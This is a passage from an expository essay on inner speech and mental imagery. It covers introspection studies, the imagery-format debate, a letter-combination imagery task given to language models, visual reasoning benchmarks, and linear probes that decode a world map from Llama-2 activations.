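| Words in the right place, out of 5: unrelated words | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words in the right place: look-alikes | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words in the right place: sound-alikes | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes spelled alike | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct on rhymes spelled differently | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct on pairs that don't rhyme | 98.5% | 95.6% |
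| Correct when switching without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct on silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

People with less inner speech remembered fewer words and made more mistakes judging rhymes. They were also slightly slower at the rhymes on average, and several later summaries repeat this, but Nedergaard and Lupyan found no reliable statistical link between inner speech and speed. They found no effect of inner speech on the other two tasks. Both groups were equally good at task switching, and seeing two animals of the same kind slowed both groups by about the same amount.

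After the testing, the researchers asked participants whether they had talked to themselves aloud during the tasks. About half of each group had named the pictures aloud in the rhyme task, and about a quarter had said the words aloud in the memory task. Among these people, the gap between the groups disappeared. The benefit seems to come from having the sound of the words available, whether a person says them aloud or silently. But participants chose whether to speak, and only 23 did so in the memory task, so an experiment that told some people to talk and others to keep quiet would be more convincing.

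### What the null results suggest

People who rarely talk to themselves didn't lose their place in the switching task, although theories of self-control predicted they would, on the assumption that people keep track of what to do next by telling themselves. Lupyan suggests in Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head* that these participants may have used another method, such as keeping track on their fingers. Similarly, people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, managed tasks that psychologists had thought required such images.

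A null result can't show that anyone used a substitute, though. The study was large enough to detect only medium or large effects, so it could have missed a small disadvantage. The task may also have been so easy that nobody needed a reminder. The repeated-word method would help test the finger-counting explanation. If people with little inner speech count on their fingers, repeating "the" aloud should hardly affect their performance, but tapping with those fingers should interfere with it. The architect MX showed the opposite pattern on a visual task, which is how researchers could tell that he was relying on words.

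The two groups may have done the tasks differently. Among people with less inner speech, those who remembered more words also tended to do better at switching without a cue, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. The correlations were weaker in the other group, between about 0.16 and 0.3. Nedergaard and Lupyan take this to mean that people with less inner speech relied more on one common mechanism across tasks. With fewer than 50 people in each group, these correlations are imprecise, but they illustrate how two groups can get the same average score in different ways.

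Another result suggests that the groups had more in common than their reports imply. People remember lists of similar-sounding words badly, supposedly because they store the words by sound and then mix them up. The researchers thought that people with less inner speech might be less prone to this confusion. But that group recalled 0.67 fewer words from sound-alike lists than from lists of unrelated words, and the other group recalled 0.76 fewer, a difference too small to count as evidence for the prediction. So people who report little inner speech may still store words by sound, at least to some extent. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that their measurements can't distinguish between people whose thinking involves less speech and people who are less aware of the speech it involves. Phillips's list of explanations for aphantasia includes the same two possibilities.

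### Does anyone have no inner speech at all?

Nedergaard and Lupyan coined the word anendophasia in consultation with people who say they have no inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, welcomes their experiments but rejects the conclusion that some people have no inner speech. Their study compared people with more and less inner speech, and a difference between these groups doesn't establish that anyone has none.

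This is a fair point, and Nedergaard and Lupyan concede part of it, since many people in their low group reported having some inner speech. People could be invited to that group with a score as high as 3.5 on a five-point scale, which is above the midpoint. Fernyhough told Scientific American that being in the bottom fifth on one scale is "by no means an absence of inner speech". In the encyclopedia entry, he says it is likely that some people never use inner speech, but that current methods probably can't identify them.

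The dispute has little bearing on the argument about introspection. That argument relies on people who do well at a task while reporting very different inner processes, and people who report a little inner speech are nearly as good an example as people who report none. Lind's objection would matter much more to the claim that people can think without any inner speech.

A physical measure of inner speech would help, like the pupil and skin responses that researchers use for aphantasia, and there are some candidates. In *Inner Speech Engages the Speech Motor System in a Graded Manner*, a preliminary study of 26 people, Slivac, Schroën and Trettenbrein (2026) found that the muscles around the mouth were more active during silent verbal thinking than at rest, but less active than during reading aloud. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* reports that activity in brain areas that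 control speech rises with how loud people say their inner speech is. A test for anendophasia would have to show that such a signal is missing in people who report no inner speech. Even then, a person without the signal might still hear words inwardly instead of speaking them. Fernyhough treats inner hearing as a distinct experience, in which people seem to listen to a voice without feeling that they are producing it.

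### Sampling thoughts with a beeper

Both sides of this dispute appeal to findings from descriptive experience sampling, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed to find out what is in people's minds at particular moments. Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2010) set out the procedure in *Descriptive Experience Sampling*:

1. A participant goes about an ordinary day with a beeper that sounds at random times.
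2. At each beep, the participant writes notes about the experience that was under way when it sounded.
3. The participant collects about six such moments in a day.
4. Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes through the moments with the participant, and together they try to describe each one accurately.
5. They repeat the process on further days.

The repetition gives participants practice. Many start out believing that they think in words, and part of the interviewer's job is to help them set that belief aside and describe what was actually there. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015), in *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, argue that any good study of inner experience has to keep to specific moments, keep to experience that the investigation hasn't disturbed, put assumptions aside, and let people improve with practice. A question such as "how often do you talk to yourself in your head?" fails the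 first requirement because it doesn't ask about any particular moment.

When researchers used both questionnaires and sampling on the same people, the estimate for inner speech was about 70 per cent of the time from questionnaires and below 20 per cent from sampling. An earlier study (Heavey and Hurlburt, 2008) found inner speech in 26 per cent of the moments sampled from 30 people. So even people who do talk to themselves seem to have no inner speech most of the time.

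Studies that use a beeper can still produce very different results. Moore and Schwitzgebel used beeps to ask people about their experience while reading, and their figure for inner speech was about 20 times higher than one from a descriptive experience sampling study by Brouwers. Both figures were for the last split second before the beep. Hurlburt (2018) calls understanding this discrepancy fundamentally important, and declines to claim that descriptive experience sampling is the ultimate method, or even an adequate one.

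The higher figures may be too high. Participants in Hurlburt's studies tend to report a lot of inner speech in their first few samples and less as they gain practice. The philosopher Edouard Machery has pointed out that people have to put a thought into words to report it, and may then conclude that it was already in words. Asking people about their habits probably also reminds them of the times when their inner voice was most noticeable, such as when they were rehearsing an argument. But the interviews could also be teaching people to describe their experience in the way the interviewers expect, which would explain the decline over several days equally well.

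The people in the comparison gave two accounts of their own minds that can't both be right, whichever figure is closer to the truth. They were asked how often they talk to themselves, which one might expect anybody to know, rather than about something hidden, such as the format of a representation or the activity of a brain region. People can be badly wrong about their own minds even on such a simple question, so a researcher who says "I think in words" may be wrong about their own thinking, even before generalizing to anyone else.

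Sampling does not settle Lind's question either, because it covers so few moments. Suppose someone has inner speech 5 per cent of the time and is beeped twelve times over two days. The chance that none of the twelve samples contains inner speech is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54 per cent. For someone who has it 20 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 7 per cent. In the 2008 study, 5 of the 30 people had no inner speech in any of their samples, but this doesn't show that they never have it.

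### Thinking without words or pictures

When people aren't talking to themselves, they often see images, have feelings or notice sensations. But many samples contain what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, the experience of a definite thought without any words, images or other symbols. *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought* (Krempel, 2023) gives the example of a woman, Abigail, who was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up that afternoon in his car or his pickup truck. She reported no sentence to that effect and no picture of either vehicle.

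Thinking without words or pictures was nearly as common as inner speech in the 2008 study. It occurred in 22 per cent of samples, and 22 of the 30 participants reported it at least once. Most of them probably didn't know beforehand that they thought this way, since people usually assume that a thought must have one or the other.

Some philosophers share that assumption. Jesse Prinz has argued that all consciousness is perceptual, so a conscious thought must involve something like seeing, hearing or another sense, and inner speech counts as a kind of hearing. He bases this partly on his own introspection. Peter Carruthers, who holds a similar view, has two explanations for reports like Abigail's. People may have had words or images in mind but forgotten them by the time they took notes. Or they may have had no conscious thought, and worked out from their situation what they must have been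 thinking.

Krempel argues that neither explanation fits the reports well. The interviewers asked specifically about how people experienced their thoughts, and the same participants had no trouble reporting words and images in other samples. Inference from the situation also seems too weak to explain some of the detail. One participant, Diane, was standing in front of a shelf of cereal, and an observer could have guessed that she was wondering whether to buy some. But she also reported considering how rarely she ate breakfast, whether the cereal might go to waste, and what it would cost. She could have explained why she was standing there without attributing all those thoughts to herself.

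Krempel points out that anyone who trusts introspection when it suggests that thought is perceptual needs a reason to distrust it when other people report the opposite. The typical mind fallacy would explain why a philosopher who always finds words or images in their own conscious thought might regard Abigail's report as a mistake.

None of this shows what format an unsymbolized thought has. Abigail experienced no sentence, but the underlying representation could still have been propositional, structured like a sentence but without sound. Nedergaard and Lupyan mention one proposal that unsymbolized thinking uses the same processes as inner speech and lacks only the conscious sound or feeling of speaking, and another that it is a different and more abstract form of thought. The boundary between unsymbolized thinking and inner speech is hard to draw because inner speech ranges from full sentences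 in a person's own voice to abbreviated fragments, and some people describe inner speech without words, as if every word were on the tip of the tongue.

### Fidelity and validity

Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, responds to both Lind and the original study by separating two ways of judging a measurement. Fidelity is whether a description matches the experience as it was. Validity, as psychologists use the word here, is whether a score relates to other things as it should, for example by predicting performance on a memory test. Descriptive experience sampling aims at fidelity, while Nedergaard and Lupyan's experiments addressed validity by showing that questionnaire scores predict how well people remember words and judge rhymes.

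A questionnaire about inner speech can predict memory even if every answer is wrong. Suppose everyone overestimates their inner speech by 50 percentage points, so someone who talks to themselves 10 per cent of the time answers 60, and someone who does so 30 per cent of the time answers 80. The questionnaire still puts people in the right order, so it predicts memory exactly as well as the true figures would. But a reader who took the answers literally would wrongly conclude that people spend most of their time talking to themselves.

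Hurlburt treats anendophasia as a matter of what people experience, not as a theoretical quantity that psychologists infer from test scores, and this changes what would count as evidence about it. On this view, finding out whether it exists requires describing people's experience as carefully as possible. Finding a gap in rhyme performance, or finding none, can't settle whether anyone lacks inner speech. The performance results are still useful for what Nedergaard and Lupyan wanted to know, which was whether the differences people report have consequences, and they show that for some tasks they do.

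Interpretability researchers can run into the same problem. Suppose that a linear probe labelled "uncertainty" predicts from a model's activations which of its answers will be wrong. This is a kind of validity, and it may be enough for deciding which answers to check. But the probe might be picking up rare words in the question, which would predict errors if the model does worse on unfamiliar topics. In that case "uncertainty" would misdescribe what the activations encode, however good the predictions were. A researcher could test this with questions that contain rare words but that the model nearly always gets right. If the probe still signals uncertainty, the label is probably wrong. The researcher could also change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model becomes more hesitant, a causal intervention for which Hurlburt has no equivalent. A model's written reasoning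 may likewise predict its answer without describing how the model arrived at it.

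## A mental imagery task given to people and language models

The studies of inner speech compared people's reports with their performance. Psychologists have also tried to infer the format of mental images from performance alone, mostly from how long people take to answer. They have disagreed for half a century about whether this can work. The dispute now bears on AI because two researchers gave a classic imagery task to language models, found that the best models outscored people, and used the scores to argue for a particular format.

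### What response times seemed to show

"Mental imagery" can mean an experience or a kind of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that writers often confuse the two. Both sides in the imagery dispute accepted that people have the experience, but they disagreed about the representation behind it. Stephen Kosslyn and others held that the representation is imagistic, while Zenon Pylyshyn held that it is propositional. The textbook chapter *Theories of Mental Representation* describes the experience as more of a by-product on Pylyshyn's view.

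The best-known evidence that mental images are like pictures came from mental rotation. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler reported that response times rose steadily with the angle of rotation, as if people were turning an object in their heads at a constant speed.

Kosslyn and colleagues reported a similar result for distance in 1978. Participants memorized a map of a fictional island, focused on one landmark in their mental image, and scanned across to another. Scanning took longer when the landmarks were further apart on the map. This seemed to support the view that mental images are like pictures rather than lists of facts, since a list has no distances to cross.

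Pylyshyn's tacit-knowledge objection was that the participants may only have been doing what the instructions asked. People know without thinking about it that a longer journey takes more time, so if someone asks them to imagine scanning across a map, they may reproduce the timing they would expect from really doing so. Similarly, someone who imagines a kettle coming to the boil will probably let it take a while because they know that real kettles do. In support of the objection, Pylyshyn reported that distance stopped mattering when people only had to say in which direction one landmark lay from another, without imagining the journey.

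### Anderson: different formats can predict the same data

John Anderson had argued for propositional theories himself, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) he made a more general objection that neither side could win with behavioural evidence, because no one can derive predictions from a format without specifying the processes that work on it.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had argued that gradual mental rotation makes sense if a mental image is a picture but is odd if it is a set of statements. With statements, a half-turn ought to be especially easy, since every "left" becomes "right" and every "above" becomes "below", while a 45-degree turn requires more complicated changes. But people take longer to imagine a half-turn than a 45-degree turn. Anderson replied that a picture doesn't have to turn gradually either, since a computer can redraw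 one at 180 degrees as quickly as at one degree. Gradual turning is an extra assumption in both theories.

A simplified version of Anderson's example, with invented times, shows how the mimicry works. Two imaginary minds each see a tilted letter and must say whether it is a normal R or a mirror image. Both bring the letter upright before answering. One mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. The other stores it as a set of statements: the letter has a straight stem, it has a loop on one side near the top, and the stem tilts by a certain number of degrees. Suppose seeing the letter and answering take 500 milliseconds in total, and each change to the stored letter adds 20 milliseconds.

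| | Tilt of 60° | Tilt of 120° | Tilt of 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, turned 10° at a time | 620 ms | 740 ms | 860 ms |
| Statements, tilt reduced by 10° at a time | 620 ms | 740 ms | 860 ms |
| Picture, redrawn upright in one step | 520 ms | 520 ms | 520 ms |
| Statements, tilt set to zero in one step | 520 ms | 520 ms | 520 ms |

An experimenter who found the rising response times could conclude that the mind being tested works in small steps, but not whether each step changes a picture or a number. The architect MX's response times stayed flat for rotations between 40 and 160 degrees, which suggests that he used a different process from most people but doesn't show whether that process used pictures or numbers.

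Anderson proved the point in general. Let T be a step that changes one picture into another, and let f be a rule that translates pictures into statements, with f⁻¹ translating them back. A mind that uses statements can then replace T with

new statements = f(T(f⁻¹(old statements))).

In words, it translates the statements into a picture, turns the picture, and translates the result back. It can often take a shortcut, such as subtracting ten from the tilt. Either way, this mind's state matches the first mind's state at every step, so it gives the same answers. It also takes the same time if its steps can run as fast as the original ones.

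The proof holds only if the translation keeps every distinction the task depends on, so "the cup is left of the plate" could not replace a photograph in a task about the distance between the cup and the plate. The assumption about speed is harder to assess. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support such sweeping conclusions, and that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively. This seems right wherever we know how fast a system can carry out each operation, because we could then detect a mimic that had to make slow translations. Anderson allowed that simplicity and efficiency might count for or against a theory, but expected the choice between pictures and propositions to remain open "barring decisive physiological data".

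Such data are hard to get from a brain. When a language model's weights are public, researchers can record and change any of its activations, so they do not have to rely on behaviour. But the companies behind the models that did best on the imagery task keep their weights private.

### The umbrella and 59 other items

Imagine a capital D. Rotate it 90 degrees to the left, then attach a capital J to the centre of its flat bottom edge. The curve of the D is now on top, so the result looks like an umbrella with a hooked handle.

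Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published this item in 1989. The object should be recognizable only after the last step, so psychologists have taken success to mean that people build a picture in their heads and then look at it. In *Artificial Phantasia*, Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales adapted the task for language models. They used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, each with two to four steps. In one, two lowercase o's sit side by side, a third rests on top of them, and a v goes underneath. The result might be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. A harder item combines an S, a C, a D and a horizontal line into a computer mouse.

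A hundred people each tried 15 items. They listened to recorded instructions, so that seeing a printed letter would not influence the one they imagined, and they were not allowed to draw. The models received the instructions as text. Since many items have more than one reasonable answer, 376 other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the finished figure, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These raters kept giving high marks to literal answers such as "bd", so the researchers also rated all the answers and averaged the two sets of ratings.

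| | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The researchers count o3 among the models that beat people, but its p-value of .0067 is above their own significance threshold of .0028. They set that threshold by dividing the usual .05 by 18, the number of comparisons they made, to reduce the risk of being misled by chance. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro all met it, so the main finding stands without o3.

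The models had an advantage that the table doesn't show. They could write down the result of each step before answering, which is a bit like using pen and paper, and the human participants had to do without that. The reasoning effort setting controls how much text a model writes for itself before it answers. GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 with minimal effort to 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. With minimal effort, when it wrote hardly any notes, GPT-5 did much worse than people.

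People's scores on the VVIQ, a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, did not predict how well they did on the task. The correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.17) and not statistically significant. The one participant who reported no imagery at all, the lowest possible VVIQ score, came fifth out of 100, though a single case is weak evidence. Three others who reported weak imagery came 15th, 53rd and 56th. Of the seven people who reported extremely vivid imagery, three came between 18th and 24th, and four between 77th and 94th.

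### Do the scores show a propositional format?

McCarty and Morales consider three ways in which a model might solve these items:

- **Purely propositional.** The model has never trained on images. Everything it knows about shapes comes from text, and it reasons about them in statements.
- **Propositional, with help from images.** Training on images has taught the model visual facts that text may not contain, but it stores them in a language-like format.
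- **Pictorial.** The model builds and manipulates something like a picture.

They favour a propositional explanation, in which a model could solve the task without using a picture at any step. It could write that a D has a flat side on the left and a curve on the right, that turning it left puts the flat side at the bottom and makes a dome, and that a dome with a hook hanging from it is an umbrella. This explanation also fits the rise in scores with reasoning effort, since the extra reasoning consists of text.

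But writing more sentences would also help a system that updated some internal layout after each one, because each piece of text a model writes gives it another round of computation, whatever format that computation uses. The written steps may also describe the computation inaccurately, just as a person can talk through a problem while picturing it.

The drawing result is similarly ambiguous. When the researchers made o3 generate an image at every step and use it in its answer, the score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. This could mean that o3 doesn't think in pictures, since drawing might be expected to help a system that does. But the drop could also come from bad sketches, because image generators often make mistakes when they combine several parts, and a wrong sketch would mislead even a person with excellent imagery. McCarty and Morales use the same weakness in image generation to argue against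 the pictorial hypothesis. They assume that an internal picture would have the same faults as an image generator's output, which nobody has shown.

Another problem is that the paper treats language models as systems whose processing is "primarily propositional, specifically, linguistic". Anderson warned against equating "propositional" with "verbal". A proposition is an abstract statement that can be true or false, distinct from the words that express it. A language model takes in words but immediately turns them into lists of numbers. An experiment would need to find out whether those lists have the structure of statements.

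McCarty and Morales did not examine any activations, and could not have done so for the models that did best. These models accept images as input, so the purely propositional hypothesis, which concerns models that have never trained on images, does not apply to them. But the companies that built them disclose little about how they were trained, so it is hard to say how much images contributed to their performance. The researchers make a good case that memory of published examples cannot explain the scores, because most items were new and no model solved all the old ones, but this does not show how the models solved the task.

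The open models, which outsiders could examine, did badly. The comparison most relevant to the hypotheses is between Qwen 3, a text model, and Qwen 3 VL, which also accepts images. Qwen 3 VL scored higher (1.99 against 1.58), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .109), and both models scored so far below people that there was little success to explain.

The paper also discusses a spatial alternative. As Phillips argued about aphantasics, someone can represent where things are without representing how they look. Language models may likewise extract the arrangement of the letters from text, and other work has found spatial information in their activations. If people also rely on layout for this task, that would explain why VVIQ scores did not matter, since the questionnaire is about how things look. The spatial hypothesis differs from the propositional one because a set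 of coordinates can represent layout without being a picture or a sentence.

*Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, a later conference abstract by McCarty and Morales (2026), reports that people and models made radically different mistakes on a large proportion of the items. Models tended to agree with one another on an answer more than people did, though individual human answers often earned higher ratings. The researchers now warn that similar scores may come from different computations. By Anderson's reasoning, the different mistakes are good evidence that people and models use different combinations of format and process, but they don't show which of the two differs.

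### Puzzles that arrive as pictures

The letter task comes in words, and its parts are shapes that anyone can describe. Models have done much worse when they had to measure something in an image and extend it. Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperphantasia*, built 1,200 such puzzles, of four kinds, and named the set after the condition of having unusually vivid imagery. These are the results at the hardest level, including a later test of Gemini 3 Pro:

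| Puzzle | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join numbered dots and read the number they form | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Name an object from dots along its outline | 95% | 68% | 25% |
| Extend a broken side of a triangle to the right point | 89% | 43% | 25% |
| Predict where a thrown ball will land | 52% | 24% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the letter task but did no better than chance at predicting where a ball would land. It was nearly perfect at joining numbered dots, though Sepehri and colleagues point out that a model can solve those puzzles by memorizing which connections make which digit.

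A low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks imagination. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open models could not read the number in any puzzle even when the researchers drew in the connecting lines to make it plainly visible. Practice also made a large difference. After training on easier ball puzzles, a small Qwen model improved from 18 to 44 per cent on the hardest ones, not far below the human score.

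Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, tried to make up for GPT-5.2's lack of mental imagery with an external program. The model was shown a stack of cubes and had to say which of three other stacks was not a rotated version of it. On its own it got 50 per cent right, compared with about 79 per cent for people in an earlier study. When the program stored the stacks in three dimensions, rotated them on request and returned pictures, the model still got only 50 to 62.5 per cent right over ten runs. Its accuracy was as high as 97.5 per cent when the program could put all the stacks in a standard position, so that the model only had to spot the odd one out. The difficulty seems to be in seeing how two views relate. Given two pictures of an object 15 degrees apart, GPT-5.2 identified the direction of rotation correctly in one case out of six.

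Hayashi and Hirata call this "functional aphantasia" and stress that they mean it as a metaphor. The metaphor is still misleading, because most people with aphantasia can do mental rotation. Also, the program stored and rotated the object, which is the part of the task that imagery is supposed to do.

Newer models have superseded GPT-5.2 and all the models that McCarty and Morales tested. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with images. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. An AI judge assigned these causes, though a second AI judge arrived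 at almost the same share.

Extra reasoning did little to fix the visual errors. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four variants of a question correctly on every one of several tries. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised this figure from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual ones. GPT-5's large gain from reasoning on the letter task looks much more like the gain on mathematical and symbolic questions. This suggests that the letter task, at least when given as text, is like a symbolic problem for a model, even if people experience it as a visual one.

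Different kinds of questions were also hard for people and models. In the pool from which the researchers chose the final set, people were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, and the order was reversed for models.

Two other recent benchmarks suggest the same thing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), researchers sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks, and attributed 53 per cent to perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged that a person was looking at the viewer because their head faced forward, although their eyes were turned to the left. The researchers caution that such mistakes do not prove perception was the cause.

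### Looking inside models that can be opened

Test scores don't show whether training on images changes how a model handles text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this with a causal intervention on open models. They calculated the direction between a model's average internal state for text and its average state for images, then removed that direction from the model's activations while it worked on text-only problems.

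When one direction was removed from a model called Chameleon-7B, its accuracy at following written instructions for moving around a grid fell by 27.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. Removing random directions did not have this effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered accuracy on the grid task by 2 points. So Chameleon was relying on something it had acquired by training on images, even when it was given no image.

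The results varied between models. In the Qwen family, a text-only model already depended on a similar direction, and training on images seems to have strengthened it. The intervention also harmed mental rotation and paper folding, but only the Qwen models could do those tasks well enough for the researchers to measure a drop. Zhang and colleagues chose the term "vision-shaped" to leave the format of the information open, because they had shown that models use the information but not that they build anything like a picture.

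Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, found no such benefit. They gave models a list of line coordinates and asked how many rectangles and trapeziums the lines would form. Models trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts, although they did much better when shown the finished drawing. Probes also found no more visual structure in their activations than in those of the text-only models. The two studies may be compatible. Text training alone seems to provide some of the relevant structure in Qwen, one of the two model families that Singh and colleagues tested. Telling a rectangle from a trapezium also requires estimating angles, unlike following directions around a grid.

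Singh and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the text alone, the activations it would have had if it had seen the drawing. After this training, it did better on the text version, even with more complicated figures than it had trained on. Whether a model represents a described scene in a vision-like way may therefore depend on its training.

Rotation, where the imagery dispute began, is still difficult for many models. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), models could easily read a string of characters turned upside down, but struggled to predict what a string would become if rotated, even when the whole task was in text. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), models could usually tell that an object had rotated, but were poor at judging by how much. A linear probe did substantially better than the models' own answers on a coarse version of the question, so the models had some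 of the information but failed to use it.

*SpatialProbe* (2026) offers a clue to what goes wrong. It gave 18 models an image and a written description of a change to one of the objects. The models' internal record of the object's position changed to match a described move, but their record of its orientation did not change after a described rotation. In that case, the activations only marked the object as changed. Including the object's original orientation in the question raised accuracy by 50.7 percentage points for half-turns but lowered it by 3.3 points for quarter-turns, because the models treated any rotation as a half-turn.

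Kosslyn and Pomerantz had expected something similar from a mind that used statements. They thought it would find half-turns easy, because it would only have to swap the relations, and smaller turns harder. Anderson's objection still applies to the pattern of answers, since a process that worked on pictures could also turn everything back to front. But the researchers also looked inside the models and found no sign of an object turning.

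## The world map decoded from language models

To say how a rotated letter will look, a model has to work out an arrangement that may not appear in its training text, but that text contains many statements about where real places are. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for this geographic knowledge in Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the models' activations. When plotted, the predictions formed recognizable continents.

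Gurnee and Tegmark decoded a world map from text-only models and concluded that such models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", meaning a coherent model of whatever produced the text. This is a narrower claim than that the models contain a map, which anyone who sees the decoded map will be tempted to suppose. How much the map supports even the narrower claim depends on how they obtained it.

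### From names to coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, with each name paired with a place or a date. These are their results for the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average.

| Names | Number of names | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 |
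| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 |

They ran each name through the model separately and saved the activation at the end of the name, at every layer. Then they fitted a kind of linear probe called ridge regression:

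W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here A is a table with one row for each place and one column for each number in an activation, of which the largest model has 8,192. Y is a table of the true latitudes and longitudes, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. W contains the probe's weights, and multiplying A by W gives its predictions. The formula picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

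‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error, and the second is a penalty for large weights. If an activation had only one number, a, the weight would be the sum of a × y over all the places, divided by λ plus the sum of a². A larger λ therefore pulls the weight towards zero. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training places that don't hold for new ones. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ using the training places and measured R² on places the probe had not seen.

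More flexible probes, which could have detected a nonlinear encoding, did barely better, with an R² of 0.93 on the world places. The predictions improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve location information whenever it reads a place name. However, some of the names contained clues to the location, since about a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

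### A map from a model that knows only countries

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could produce a good map from a model that contains no map. Suppose a model represents which of three invented countries, Aldia, Borvia or Cestria, a town is in, and nothing else about its location. The activation for a town has three numbers, one for each country, and the model sets the number for the town's country to 1.

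During training, the probe sees many towns from each country along with their true coordinates. It can do no better than learn the average position of each country's towns:

latitude = 60 × first number + 30 × second number − 30 × third number

longitude = 10 × first number + 20 × second number + 60 × third number

These are its predictions for six new towns, as latitude and longitude in degrees:

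| Town | Country | Activation | Probe's prediction | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arn | Aldia | 1, 0, 0 | 60, 10 | 63, 12 |
| Ask | Aldia | 1, 0, 0 | 60, 10 | 57, 8 |
| Bel | Borvia | 0, 1, 0 | 30, 20 | 33, 22 |
| Bon | Borvia | 0, 1, 0 | 30, 20 | 27, 18 |
| Cam | Cestria | 0, 0, 1 | −30, 60 | −27, 62 |
| Cor | Cestria | 0, 0, 1 | −30, 60 | −33, 58 |

R² is 0.99 for both coordinates, and a plot of the predictions shows three countries in the right places. But the model has no information about which of Arn and Ask is further north, and nothing in its activations places Aldia north of Borvia. If Aldia and Cestria swapped places on the globe, the activations could stay the same. A probe trained on the new coordinates would learn new weights, draw the new map, and score just as well, because the probe learns the geometry from the labels.

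To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out of the training data, then looked at where each probe located places in that country. In the invented model, a probe trained without any Cestrian towns would not have learned what the third number means, and could only produce some default estimate.

If the probe puts Lima in Bolivia, its error is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lima than that. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, the average error on world places was 0.07 when the probe's training data included the country and 0.16 when it didn't. Leaving out a US state raised the error from 0.12 to 0.19, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random guessing.

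The probe usually put a country left out of its training data in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot, so the activations contain more than a separate label for each country. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, and say that the probes are "memorizing the transformation from model coordinates to human coordinates". They also found that the probe needed far fewer principal components of the activations to put places in roughly the right order than to get their positions right, which supports the same conclusion.

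They add that broader labels could produce the same pattern. If the invented model also had a fourth number for "northern country", shared by Aldia and Borvia, a probe trained without Aldia would still put it in the north. The model would then represent regions as well as countries, but it still wouldn't have coordinates.

Researchers can limit memorization by working without a trained probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) chose a few examples from opposite ends of a scale, subtracted one set of vectors from the other, and ranked everything else along the resulting line. This recovered a rough order in both time and space. A few examples don't contain the location of every country, so some of the order must come from the vectors themselves, though vectors can have that kind of order for quite ordinary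 reasons.

### The same map from word statistics

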